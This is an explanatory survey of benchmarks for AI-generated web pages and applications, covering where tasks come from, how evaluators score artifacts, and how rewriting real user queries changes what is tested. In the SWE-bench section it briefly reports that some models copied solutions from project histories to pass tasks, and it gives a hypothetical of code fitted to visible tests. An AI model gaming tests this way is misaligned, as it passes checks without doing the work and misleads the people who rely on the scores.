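# Benchmarks for web pages and applications written by language models: where the tasks come from, how varied they are, and how the results are tested

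## What these benchmarks test and what they are made of

Language models can write a working web page, game, simulation or small application from a short request. A benchmark for this work is a fixed set of requests and a procedure for scoring the results. The model writes code, a browser runs it, and a program, another model or a person judges what appears. Dozens of these benchmarks exist, and they differ in where the requests come from, how much help the model gets while it writes, and how the results are tested.

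Part of the reason for building such things is that people often like them better than text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, compared ordinary chat replies with interfaces that a model generated for the question at hand, and measured an improvement of up to 72% in human preference. But a page can look finished and still do nothing useful when somebody clicks on it. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), a suite of 201 interactive scientific applications, found exactly this pattern: the models reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete, and then struggled to make them respond coherently. (Its budget left out Claude and some other leading models.)

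### The request and the coding harness

*MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks, from card games to chemistry experiments. An imagined request of roughly the same kind, to simulate the solar system, will serve as an example of how the benchmark works from start to finish.

A query is the request given to the model, in words, images or both. A real-user query is one that somebody first typed because they wanted the result, even if researchers later rewrote or expanded it for a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues rewrite their queries to be explicit and self-contained because they want to test whether a model can build what is requested rather than guess what a vague sentence meant.

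The model usually receives the query through a coding harness, software that supplies instructions, file tools and build commands and may allow several attempts. MiniAppBench's harness does little more than add about a page of rules to the query. The model must return one complete web page that calls no outside services and lets the user change variables and see the results change. One rule bans Google's font server, which is unreachable from Chinese networks. For the solar-system query, the rules make it clear to the model that a still picture of the eight planets is not enough.

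*LiveEvalBench* (2026) uses even less, with a single instruction in front of the query, one turn, and each provider's default settings. By contrast, *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's models inside Codex and all others inside Claude Code, two coding tools in which a model works through many steps before delivering a result. Both choices are defensible, because the bare setting comes closer to isolating the model and the full one is closer to how developers work. In either setting, the score reflects both the model and the harness.

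### The artifact

An artifact is the model's output, which a user can open and operate. Nearly all artifacts in these benchmarks combine three languages: HTML, CSS and JavaScript. MDN's *What is JavaScript?*, a tutorial on Mozilla's site for web developers, explains them with a single button. HTML puts the button on the page and labels it "Player 1: Chris". CSS sets its colour, font and rounded corners. When a user clicks the button and enters a new name, JavaScript changes the label. In a solar-system page, HTML might hold a title, a speed slider and a drawing area, CSS would arrange them, and JavaScript would calculate each planet's position many times a second.

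When a browser loads the page, it builds a tree of the page's elements in memory, called the Document Object Model (DOM). According to MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, programs can read this tree and change its structure, style and content. After the click on the player's button, the new name is in the DOM, while the HTML file on disk still has the old one. The DOM is useful for testing because a program can read the tree, click something, and read the tree again to see what changed.

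Many games and simulations draw their graphics on a canvas, which is a single element in the DOM whatever it displays. A program that reads only the DOM can detect the canvas but not what is drawn on it, such as the planets in a simulation.

Larger applications often use React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces out of components. The programmer describes how each component should look for given data, and React updates the affected components when the data changes. A React project usually spans many files. MiniAppBench offers a React option whose recommended layout has eleven files, including a list of the outside packages the project needs and the settings for a build tool. Software has to install the packages and assemble the files before anyone can use the page. For its published scores, MiniAppBench instead requires one self-contained HTML file, with the styling and the program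 inside it, which a browser can open directly.

The difference matters because a project in several files can fail for reasons that have little to do with the application itself. In a small example from MDN, the button stops working if its script is moved into a separate file as a module and the page is opened straight from disk, because browsers refuse to load modules that way. The program is the same; it just needs a local server. When Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 build 369 applications, nine could not be deployed, for reasons that included missing files and wrongly declared network ports. Such failures are faults in the model's work for someone who wants a finished product, but mostly noise for someone who wants to know whether the model understands orbits. The single-file rule removes much of that noise, along with any evidence about whether the model can organise a project.

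### The evaluator and the score

The evaluator is the whole procedure that turns an artifact into a score. Most evaluators that run the page use browser automation, which is software that operates a browser as a person would with a mouse and keyboard. They often use Playwright, which controls Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, the engines behind most browsers, through one set of commands. Those commands can come from a fixed test script or an AI agent. Each click, keystroke or drag is one evaluator action.

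In MiniAppBench an evaluator agent, a language model with access to Playwright, opens the solar-system page and tries it out. Zhang and colleagues give the agent four things:

- the query
- the source code
- the running page
- a reference

A reference is what a benchmark compares the result with, such as a target design or a test suite. In MiniAppBench it is a list of points to inspect, which a language model wrote under guidelines from human experts. For the solar system, a sensible point would be that Mercury orbits faster than Neptune. The agent uses the list to decide where to look, but follows the query if the two disagree. The maintainers of the benchmark's *MiniApp Leaderboard* publish the references for 100 of the tasks and hold back the other 400, on which they rank the models.

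The agent is not allowed to take screenshots. It works from the DOM, the console messages and the code, and it can run JavaScript inside the page to read the program's variables. This lets it check things drawn on a canvas, such as a planet, whose position is stored as a number even when the DOM has no element for it. Judging how the planets look is harder with this method.

A judge model can then read the collected evidence and give the score. MiniAppBench uses one agent for both exploring and judging. Liu and colleagues separate the two stages. Their exploring agent never sees the acceptance criteria, and judges go through its records afterwards. They fear that an agent given a checklist will look only for what is on it.

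MiniAppBench's agent gives each artifact three scores between 0 and 1. The intention score measures whether the application meets the user's goal, the static score whether the right elements are there and in order, and the dynamic score how the application behaves in use. An artifact passes only if its lowest score is at least 0.8. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for an application that shows universal gravitation. The model's application showed an apple falling to the ground and scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so it failed.

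The low score had two causes. First, in the paper's sketch of the code, the program adds gravity multiplied by the elapsed time to the apple's position in every frame, so the apple falls at a constant speed instead of accelerating. The program should have added that amount to the apple's speed, then used the speed to move the apple. Casual viewers could easily miss this error because the apple still falls down the screen. Second, the apple disappeared after repeated clicks, which people tend to get bored of checking. The artifact fails because the rule uses the lowest of its three scores, which was 0.3. It would have passed comfortably if the rule had used the middle score.

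A model's pass rate is the share of the 500 tasks it passes. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate in the paper, 45.46%, and the average over sixteen models was 17.05%. On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues list higher rates for two early-2026 models, 61.8% for GLM-5 and 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another suite's pass rate may be a share of test cases or checklist items instead of whole tasks, which makes the same percentage much easier to achieve. For example, an application that meets nine of its ten requirements scores 90% if each requirement is counted separately, but zero if it must meet all of them to pass.

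### Four families of benchmark

The oldest group of benchmarks tests code that doesn't involve a web page. In code-generation tests such as HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (500), the model writes a short function and a program checks its answers. SWE-bench uses a similar approach with 2,294 bugs in existing software projects. Because these benchmarks have clear right answers, they are easy to score and their results are hard to dispute. None of them tests whether a model can make something a person could use.

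In interface cloning, the model sees a screenshot or a sketch and writes code to reproduce it, and the evaluator measures how close the copy comes. Pix2Code, Web2Code and FullFront are examples. According to *MulFCoder* (2026), early systems translated screenshots into small special-purpose layout languages, later ones wrote HTML directly, and recent benchmarks have added tests that run the result. The target design shows how the page should look, but not what should happen when the user presses a button.

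The third and most varied family is web development from a written request. Some suites give the model a single request for the whole artifact. These include MiniAppBench, WebGen-Bench, with 101 requests for sites made of several files, and ArtifactsBench, with 1,825 requests for interactive visual pieces. Others, such as Web-Bench and FronTalk, use development rounds, in which the model keeps changing the same artifact in response to successive requests. Even suites that sound alike may have little overlap. For MiniAppBench, Zhang and colleagues removed every query that a standard list with add, edit and delete buttons would satisfy, along with anything that needs live web access or a private database. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can build an online shop.

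Human-preference benchmarks don't use a reference. On Code Arena, a public leaderboard, people see two applications that different models built for the same request and choose the one they prefer. WebDevJudge has a fixed set of 654 items for the same kind of comparison. Votes capture qualities that are hard to write into a checklist, such as whether a game is fun, but repeating them takes time and money. Builders of automatic evaluators therefore often report agreement, the share of cases in which the automatic verdict matches the human one. The cases may be single artifacts, pairs of artifacts or the order of whole models, and a figure for one kind of case can't be used as a figure for another.

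### One table that compares them

Anyone choosing among these suites would like to see them side by side. Zhang and colleagues provide such a table, and three of its columns raise the questions that matter most for a choice:

- Real-user queries get a yes or a no, according to whether the queries came from real users.
- Task diversity depends on the number of primary task categories. Fewer than three is low, three to five is mid and more than five is high.
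- Task complexity depends on the number of steps in the evaluation protocol. One step is low, two to five is mid and more than five is high.

A fourth column grades how far the tasks depend on real-world principles, such as physics or common sense. MiniAppBench is marked "yes" for real-user queries. The grades for eight of the web suites follow.

| Suite | Kind of task | Tasks | Diversity | Complexity | Real-world principles |
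|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Code | Interface cloning | 5,250 | Low | Low | Low |
| FullFront | Interface cloning | 50 | Low | High | Low |
| WebGen-Bench | Multi-file development | 101 | Mid | High | Low |
| Web-Bench | Development in rounds | 50 | High | High | Low |
| FronTalk | Development in rounds | 100 | Low | High | Low |
| ArtifactsBench | Interactive visual artifacts | 1,825 | High | Mid | Mid |
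| WebDevJudge | Preference between two results | 654 | Mid | High | Mid |
| MiniAppBench | Small custom applications | 500 | High | High | High |

MiniAppBench is the only suite with top grades in every column, but the columns were chosen for its own paper. Papers that introduce a benchmark nearly always include such a table, and the new benchmark nearly always comes out best. Liu and colleagues include one that covers sixteen suites. It compares how the evaluator explores an application and whether it measures how much of the code it has exercised, which only WebCraftBench is marked as doing. The table classes MiniAppBench's exploration as "checklist-guided", which seems at odds with the MiniAppBench paper, which insists that the reference is only a guide.

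The two tables also differ on benchmark size. FullFront has 50 tasks in one and 400 in the other, and Web-Bench has 50 in one and 1,000 in the other. The Web-Bench figures probably differ because one team counted projects and the other counted the requests inside them.

Each mark is a coarse summary by people whose own benchmark is in the comparison, so each needs checking separately. A "yes" for real users doesn't show how much of what they typed remains in the final query. The diversity grade depends on how the categories were drawn, and MiniAppBench has six, one above the threshold for "high". The complexity grade counts stages of the evaluation procedure, not the evaluator's actions or the difficulty of the request. By that count, HumanEval is also "high", although its tasks are short functions.

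## When there is a right answer: unit tests and comparison with a target design

The simplest way to score a program is to run it and compare the result with a known answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduces HumanEval, a benchmark of hand-written problems that tests short functions this way. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and the model writes the code. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Positions count from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 5 + 7 = 12.

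### How a hidden test decides

A unit test calls a function with a particular input and checks the value it returns. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The model sees the problem description, which usually includes a few examples, but not the tests.

Hiding the tests matters because a program can otherwise fit them without solving the problem. MBPP, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, includes its three tests in the prompt. One problem is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, and the tests use 70, 23 and 73. A program that returned true for 73 and false for everything else would pass. When Austin and colleagues tried extra tests that the model had not seen, most solutions still worked, with occasional exceptions.

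An older method compared the text of the model's code with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected it because a huge number of different programs can do the same job as the reference. When they scored programs with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words two texts share, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

### Several attempts at one problem

A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next. HumanEval scores therefore often take the form pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Generating exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

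pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt is wrong. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over the problems.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three are correct. Then pass@1 is 30%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only wrong attempts. The chance of choosing five wrong attempts is therefore 21/252, or 8.3%, so pass@5 is 91.7%. Treating 30% as the model's true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83.2%, but this method is biased and its estimates are too low on average.

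The choice of k can greatly change a score. Codex, the early model in the HumanEval paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is relevant in practice only if somebody can pick out the attempt that works, as a developer with a good set of tests can. Somebody who asked for a browser game would have to play up to a hundred versions to find one that works, so pass@1 is much closer to what that person gets.

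### From functions to whole projects

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can resolve reported issues in existing software. Its 2,294 tasks were selected from about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each selected change resolved a reported issue and came with suitable tests. At least one test in each task must fail before the developers' own fix and pass after it. A median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the software still works. The model receives the issue report and the project's code but not the tests, and solves the task only if every test passes after its change. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

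These suites are old now, and the history of SWE-bench is a warning for anyone building a similar one. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers select 500 of the better tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and its scores became a standard part of model announcements. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

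That percentage is about 82 tasks. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score roughly 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. The scores had also become hard to trust because, OpenAI found, models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, which they had evidently seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an unstated parameter, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it.

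OpenAI recommended a harder suite, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the suite's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work, while others check so little that incomplete work passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

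A hidden test is fair only if the request states or clearly implies everything the test checks. SWE-bench uses real issue reports and the developers' own tests, yet those tests often don't meet this condition. Writing a fair test is harder for a request such as "make me a solar system", which leaves nearly everything open.

### The button that does nothing

Even a perfect test of a function leaves most of a web page untested. Suppose the solar-system page contains a function that takes a time and returns Neptune's position. A test can call this function and check the answer to many decimal places. But the page also needs a few lines that run the function when a user moves the speed slider. If the model omits them, the function still passes every test, but the slider does nothing. The slider can also respond smoothly but move Neptune to the wrong place.

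A test script can move the slider itself, and Web-Bench uses such scripts for applications that grow over many rounds. The older code suites have no such scripts. A variant called SWE-bench Multimodal adds images for issues with user interfaces, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), but the model still repairs an existing project.

A model's score on repairing code can be a poor guide to how well it builds an application. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) had models build complete web applications and tested the results in a browser. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 points apart on SWE-Bench, which tests code repair, but 42.7 points apart on this task. Some of the larger gap may come from the set-up, because MiniMax could not see its pages in the browser.

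### Comparing two screenshots

In interface cloning, the right answer is instead a picture of the finished page. *pix2code* (Beltramelli, 2017) trained a neural network to turn a single screenshot into code, using synthetic examples for three platforms. The designs were simple, and for years most later work also used simple or synthetic pages.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved to real web pages in *Design2Code*. They started with 127,900 pages, filtered out those that were too long, too simple or duplicated, replaced photos and other media with placeholders, and picked 484 by hand. Their evaluator compares screenshots. Like the HumanEval team, they decided against comparing code, because very different code can produce the same page and a tiny difference in code can ruin it.

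An imagined tip calculator shows how the five scores work. The target page has five pieces of text: a heading, the label "Bill amount", a "Calculate" button, the label "Results" and a small footer. Their areas are 50, 16, 16, 14 and 4 units. The model's copy has no footer. It also has "Result" instead of "Results", which takes up 12 units rather than 14, and its button is too low by 5% of the page's height. Software finds the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs them up by their wording. It then calculates the following:

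- **Block-match** is the area of the paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks, counting both pages. The paired blocks cover 96 units in the target and 94 in the copy, and the missing footer adds 4 to the total, so the score is 190/194, or 0.98. Text that the model made up would lower the score in the same way.
- **Text** is twice the number of characters two paired blocks share, divided by the number of characters in both. "Results" and "Result" get 12/13, or 0.92. The other three pairs get 1, and the average is 0.98.
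- **Position** is 1 minus the distance between the centres of two paired blocks. The distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, as a fraction of the page. The button gets 0.95 and the average is 0.99.
- **Colour** depends on CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look to people. The colours here are identical, so the score is 1.
- **CLIP** is the name of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. The software first paints over the text in both screenshots, then measures how close the two lists are. For pages this similar, the score would be close to 1.

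Suppose the copy contains no JavaScript. A user can type in a bill and press "Calculate", but no tip appears. The table compares this copy with one that works and matches the target exactly.

| Measure | Working copy | Dead copy |
|---|---|---|
| Block-match | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Text | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Position | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calculates a tip | Yes | No |

The dead copy would have perfect scores if not for the footer, the missing letter and the misplaced button. It can also score higher than a calculator that works. If a model built a working calculator but moved the button half a page to the right, that calculator's position score would drop to 0.90.

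Design2Code is meant to test only static pages, and Si and colleagues list dynamic pages as future work. Using its score to choose a model for building calculators would therefore be a mistake. The scores can also miss controls that have no text. A slider with no text, for example, can affect only the CLIP score because it isn't a text block.

Other cloning suites use different measures. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Web2Code uses scores such as BLEU for text and SSIM for images. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches. FullFront has a model judge the copy against the target design, which allows more sensible verdicts about small differences, but the score doesn't come from an exact formula. Both suites score a single image of the page, so the tip calculator that doesn't work would do well on either.

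A benchmark can also hide the target from the model. In the web-page task of Yue, Zhu and colleagues' *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), the model starts with a deliberately incomplete description of one of 50 pages. In each of twenty rounds, it submits a version and asks one yes-or-no question about how that version differs from the target. GPT-5-mini, the best of six models, improved from 54.57 points with a single round to 57.62 with all twenty, while Kimi-k2 hardly improved. This is closer to working for a client who can't quite describe what they want, but the right answer is still a static picture.

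### Is the closest copy the best page?

Si and colleagues checked their scores by asking people which of two copies was more like the original. A simple statistical model that used only the five scores predicted the majority's choice 79.9% of the time. Block-match and position had the most influence on its predictions. Text similarity had a negative weight, probably because people were judging the overall look and not reading closely. Si and colleagues argue that this is a reason to keep the automatic text score. Their argument is reasonable, because the prices on a published price list need to be right even if no volunteer would notice a mistake.

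People also compared 100 of GPT-4V's copies with the original pages, without knowing which was which, and considered the copy better designed in 64% of cases. A fidelity score can't reward better design, because any improvement a model makes to an ugly page lowers the score.

The best models are also now hard to tell apart on static cloning. *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports Design2Code visual scores of 88.2 for GPT-4o, from 2024, 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, and 91.5 for the team's own model, which has only 9 billion parameters. On ArtifactsBench, whose tasks are interactive, GPT-4o scores 33.5, Claude 62.5 and the small model 45.3. A two-point lead on Design2Code is therefore weak evidence that one current model is better than another.

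### Adding behaviour to the target

To fix this, a benchmark can specify what should happen on the page as well as how it should look. Interaction2Code does this with pairs of screenshots taken before and after an interaction. The evaluator performs a fixed action on the model's page and compares the screenshots. For the tip calculator, the second screenshot would show the tip, so the copy that doesn't work would lose points. But each pair covers only one action, so a page could pass by displaying the same tip for every bill.

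IWR-Bench starts from a video of somebody using a page, which can show a longer series of actions and the changes between them. According to Yang and colleagues, its evaluator runs test suites in a browser. Vision2Web uses an agent to operate the page, but experts plan the steps in advance and specify an objective, the actions to take and the criteria for success for each one. In all three suites, the evaluator can only find faults in behaviour that somebody thought to include.

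*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough version so far. It uses designs for ten web applications and eight Android applications, with 702 pages and screens in total, from Figma, a program that designers use to draw interfaces. People marked 8,487 interactive components in these designs and recorded where each one belongs, what kind of action it should support and, where relevant, which page it should lead to. The model receives images of the pages, a file that describes their structure, and written requirements. It has to deliver a complete application with a working server and database.

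The evaluator looks for each marked component in the running application and tries it out. It gives the component two scores between 0 and 1, a localization score for being the right kind of control in the right place and a behaviour score for doing what it should. The joint score is the product of these two scores, averaged over the components that count.

Multiplying the localization and behaviour scores means that an element must be both well placed and working to score highly. Suppose an application has two buttons. One is in exactly the right place but does nothing when clicked, so it scores 1 for localization and 0 for behaviour. The other works but is somewhat out of place, so it scores 0.5 and 1. The averages are 0.75 for localization and 0.5 for behaviour, but the joint score is only 0.25, the average of 0 and 0.5.

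Guo and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and coding harness. On the web applications, 13 of them scored lower for behaviour than for localization, with averages of 0.543 and 0.642. Grok 4.6 had the best joint score on the web (0.553), and GPT-6 Astra had the best on Android (0.378). Astra placed web components more accurately than any other system but ranked seventh on the web joint score because many of its controls didn't work properly.

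In an audit of the web applications, 90.1% had at least one control that did not respond. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the designs have about 325 marked components per application and a single unresponsive control is enough for an application to be counted. The behaviour scores better show how common the problem is.

Deciding whether a control works was difficult. The evaluator at first counted a link as working if the browser's address changed. This rule matched the judgment of human inspectors only 50% of the time, because many applications show a new page without changing the address, and others change the address and then show an error. When Guo and colleagues instead checked whether the right content appeared, agreement on single controls rose to 88%. This comparison covered only 24 controls, so the figure could easily be off by several points.

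VISTA also compared the scores with people's ratings of how faithful the pages were. The correlation was 0.66 for localization and 0.04 for CLIP, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. CLIP agreed better with people's judgments in Design2Code. This is probably partly because Design2Code replaced the photos in its targets with placeholders, while VISTA's designs contain photos that the models don't have to reproduce. CLIP lowers a page's score for using a different photo, which people judging the layout may not mind. VISTA's CLIP comparison used only 20 applications, too few to be conclusive.

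In 44.5% of the runs, the model never opened the screenshots of the design it was told to copy. For two models, Guo and colleagues also compared runs with and without the screenshots and found no measurable difference in the joint score. A low score on VISTA may therefore mean that a system can't reproduce a design, or that it didn't open the screenshots.

### Where an exact answer is worth having

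Plenty of real work comes with a specification. A company may have a finished design to turn into a web page, or an old site to rebuild without visible changes. The customer is then paying for fidelity, so a benchmark that measures fidelity is better evidence than a vote on which page people like.

The separate scores also help to locate a fault, which a single overall score would not. Si and colleagues made a harder set of 80 pages, many of them very long or not in English. GPT-4o's block-match score fell from 93.0 on the ordinary set to 56.6 on the hard one, while its colour score fell only from 84.1 to 81.9. The model was leaving things out, but what it included was still roughly the right colour. When it received the page's text along with the screenshot, its block-match score on the hard set rose to 67.7.

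Once the targets exist, nobody has to look at the results, so a developer can run these measurements after every change to a model. They are also repeatable, since the same two screenshots always get the same score. Unit tests are nearly as repeatable, but they depend on old software continuing to install and run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the research group's own runs, covers 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 did not work reliably on the group's machines.

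VISTA keeps much of this precision when testing behaviour, since every lost point can be traced to a particular control on a particular page. However, somebody had to mark all 8,487 components by hand, and the marks are useful only for those 18 designs.

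## Collecting the tasks: real users' requests, rewritten requests and invented ones

Most people who ask a model for a web page type a sentence or two, without supplying a finished design or a set of tests. The queries in WebCraftBench, which Liu and colleagues collected from an internal tool at Tencent, have a median length of 105 characters. A teacher's request of exactly that length might be "make a site where my students can practise multiplication tables and get a star when they do ten in a row".

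That is enough for a helpful person to start work, but the teacher doesn't say which tables to include or whether a wrong answer resets the count to zero. Somebody building a benchmark may want to settle these questions in the request, because an explicit request is much easier to test, but then the model no longer has to resolve them.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding assistants with 1,229 task descriptions from two versions of SWE-bench, all for work on existing software. Of the developers' requests, 88% contained little more than a statement of the bug or the desired feature, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The developers wrote casually in 87% of their requests, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

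Kim and colleagues then took 381 of the benchmark tasks, cut each description down to what developers usually provide, and had a model rephrase it in a casual style. They kept the hidden tests the same. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, though the models it overtook had been at most a point ahead.

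The drop came mainly from missing information and had little to do with casual language. For bug fixes, a description of what the software should have done made a difference of about 8 points. Correcting the spelling in users' requests therefore probably doesn't change a benchmark much, but adding information that users left out makes it a different test.

### Six meanings of "real"

Papers describe their queries as real after doing very different things to them. The table shows what could happen to the teacher's request.

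| Source of the query | What the model would receive |
|---|---|
| Used as typed | The teacher's sentence, unchanged |
| Anonymised and filtered | The same sentence without any names, if reviewers think it is clear enough to keep |
| Rewritten | A tidy request for a multiplication quiz that gives a star after ten correct answers in a row |
| Expanded by a model from a real seed | A request for a quiz with three levels, a countdown and a chart of each child's mistakes |
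| Written by role-play | A request from a paid writer who is pretending to be a teacher |
| Invented | A request from a researcher whose collection needs something educational |

Rewriting changes how the teacher's request is worded and may settle a few details the teacher left open. Expansion goes further by adding a countdown, which the teacher never asked for and might not want. With role-play and invention, no real person wanted the result.

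### How MiniAppBench got from tens of millions of queries to 500

Zhang and colleagues had far more real queries than they could use for MiniAppBench, and they describe each step of the selection.

| Step | Queries left | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | Tens of millions | Collected queries from a production platform |
| Sampling and cleaning | 3,234 | Took a sample and removed incoherent text and follow-up messages |
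| Filtering by models | 1,521 | Removed queries that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all rejected |
| Filtering by experts | 1,123 | Had three people check the remaining queries |
| Expansion | 1,974 | Had a model write variants, then rewrote both seeds and variants |
| Final selection | 500 | Sampled across subjects and levels of difficulty, and checked each query by hand |

The models filtered out 53% of the queries, even though one vote was enough to keep a query. Both the models and the experts applied the criteria consistently, with Fleiss' kappa scores of 0.75 and 0.87 respectively (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The surviving queries aren't necessarily typical, because the criteria favoured requests with unusual interactions and some real-world principle behind them, and vagueness was one of the grounds for removal.

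Of the final 500 tasks, 77 (15.4%) come directly from users and 423 (84.6%) are variants that a model wrote. If all 1,123 seeds were still among the 1,974 candidates, the other 851 were variants, and about half of those reached the final set, compared with only 7% of the seeds. Zhang and colleagues say they used variants because raw queries tend to be simple and to cluster in a few subjects. A selection that deliberately includes many hard tasks will therefore leave out most raw queries.

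Even the 77 may not be in the users' own words, because the team rewrote the seeds as well as the variants.

### What happened to the solar system

One of the seeds was "Simulate the solar system." The table compares it with the variant that a model made from it.

| | Seed | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| What to show | The solar system | One planet on a flattened elliptical orbit |
| What the user can do | Not stated | Shade the area that the orbit sweeps out over a period of time |
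| Physics | Not stated | Equal times must sweep out equal areas |
| Other displays | Not stated | The planet's velocity at each moment, as an arrow |

A model given the seed has to work out what a simulation of the solar system needs. Neptune is about thirty times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so a drawing to scale squeezes the inner planets into a tiny cluster in the middle. A good application would compress the distances or let the user zoom in, though neither is in the seed. The model also has to choose how fast time passes and what the user can change.

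The expanded version already settles most of these decisions. It also states the physical law (Kepler's second), which is odd because Zhang and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether models recognise principles that users leave unsaid. After this rewriting, the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can turn a vague request into a sensible plan.

The expanded task is harder to program but easier to check. The planet has to speed up near the Sun by the right amount, which an evaluator can test by comparing two shaded areas. No such check exists for the seed. Zhang and colleagues say that their variants preserve each seed's topic and intent, but this one preserves the topic better than the intent, since somebody who asked for the solar system probably wanted more than one planet.

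### Two collections that stay closer to the users

To build *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 requests from a week of traffic on an industrial partner's online service. Where a user had asked for changes over several messages, they merged the conversation into a single request. Three experts then reviewed each request and removed those that made no sense, lacked a necessary file or didn't suit a plain HTML page. After the team also removed duplicates, 1,572 requests remained, including 123 with images and 36 with web links.

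WebCraftBench, which has the same first author, Chenxu Liu, is smaller and more recent. Its 369 queries come from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. The team removed personal details, duplicates and unusable requests, but tried not to change the colloquial language or fill in missing details. Both teams labelled their queries by the same method, so the results are easy to compare.

| | WebCoderBench | WebCraftBench |
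|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,572 | 369 |
| Clear | 49% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 46% | 36% |
| Vague | 5% | 27% |
| Colloquial | 46% | 60% |

In WebCraftBench, 63.4% of the queries are not fully specified, and the share of vague queries is more than five times as high as in WebCoderBench. Merging conversations probably explains some of the difference, because people add missing details in later messages. The two groups of users may also want different things. Two sets of real requests can differ about as much as a real set and an edited one.

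Average query length can also be misleading. In WebCraftBench, the mean is 601 characters, nearly six times the median, because a few people pasted in very long specifications. Queries range from 7 to 37,903 characters, and the longest alone raises the mean by about 100 characters.

A benchmark can keep vague requests without rewarding models for interpreting them well. In WebCoderBench, models scored slightly higher on vague requests than on clear ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because vague requests make fewer specific demands that a model can fail to meet. Their evaluator compares each application with a checklist that covers only what the user asked for. For the teacher's request, the checklist might include the quiz and the star. An application that also responded sensibly to wrong answers would get little extra credit.

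The result comes from only 78 vague requests, but the explanation is convincing and fits with the opposite result in RealSWE, where hidden tests check for a particular behaviour whether or not the request mentions it, so leaving out information lowers the score. How vagueness affects a score therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator treats details the user left out.

### Role-play and invention

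Cookie-Bench has 1,000 queries, of which 514 come from real users of an internal web-development product and of public sites where people try out models. Crowd workers wrote the other 486 by playing roles, mainly to cover kinds of page that real users rarely request. An automatic filter then screened queries for problems such as private data and unclear aims. Short phrases without enough detail were one of the two main causes of rejection among the real users' queries, so a request as brief as "Simulate the solar system" may well have been rejected.

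Yang and colleagues describe the editing in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they say they rewrote the queries as self-contained briefs so that models couldn't recall them from prompts in circulation. In the appendix, they describe minimal editing, in which reviewers removed names, merged conversations and tidied the language while keeping its tone. These changes would do little to stop a model from recognising a well-known prompt.

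Yang and colleagues report that 964 of 1,000 candidate queries remained after they removed duplicates, yet the finished benchmark has 1,000 queries. They attribute the difference to later adjustments and to duplicates that they kept on purpose as controls. A few dozen queries may therefore be near copies of others.

Language models wrote all 100 queries in *LiveEvalBench*, though the paper describes them as real-world. The team took topics from tutorials, social media and an older benchmark, and three language models rewrote each one from the point of view of an end user, a designer, a project manager and a developer. Experts then picked the 100 queries from about 4,000 candidates.

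Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) invented the tasks in *WebGen-Bench* more openly. They chose twenty categories of website after looking at what people pay for on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork. Forty doctoral students in computer science then made up 10,152 descriptions of websites in these categories, with short lists of requirements. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into full instructions, and the team picked 101 of these for the test. The instructions are explicit enough that each has between 4 and 11 test cases.

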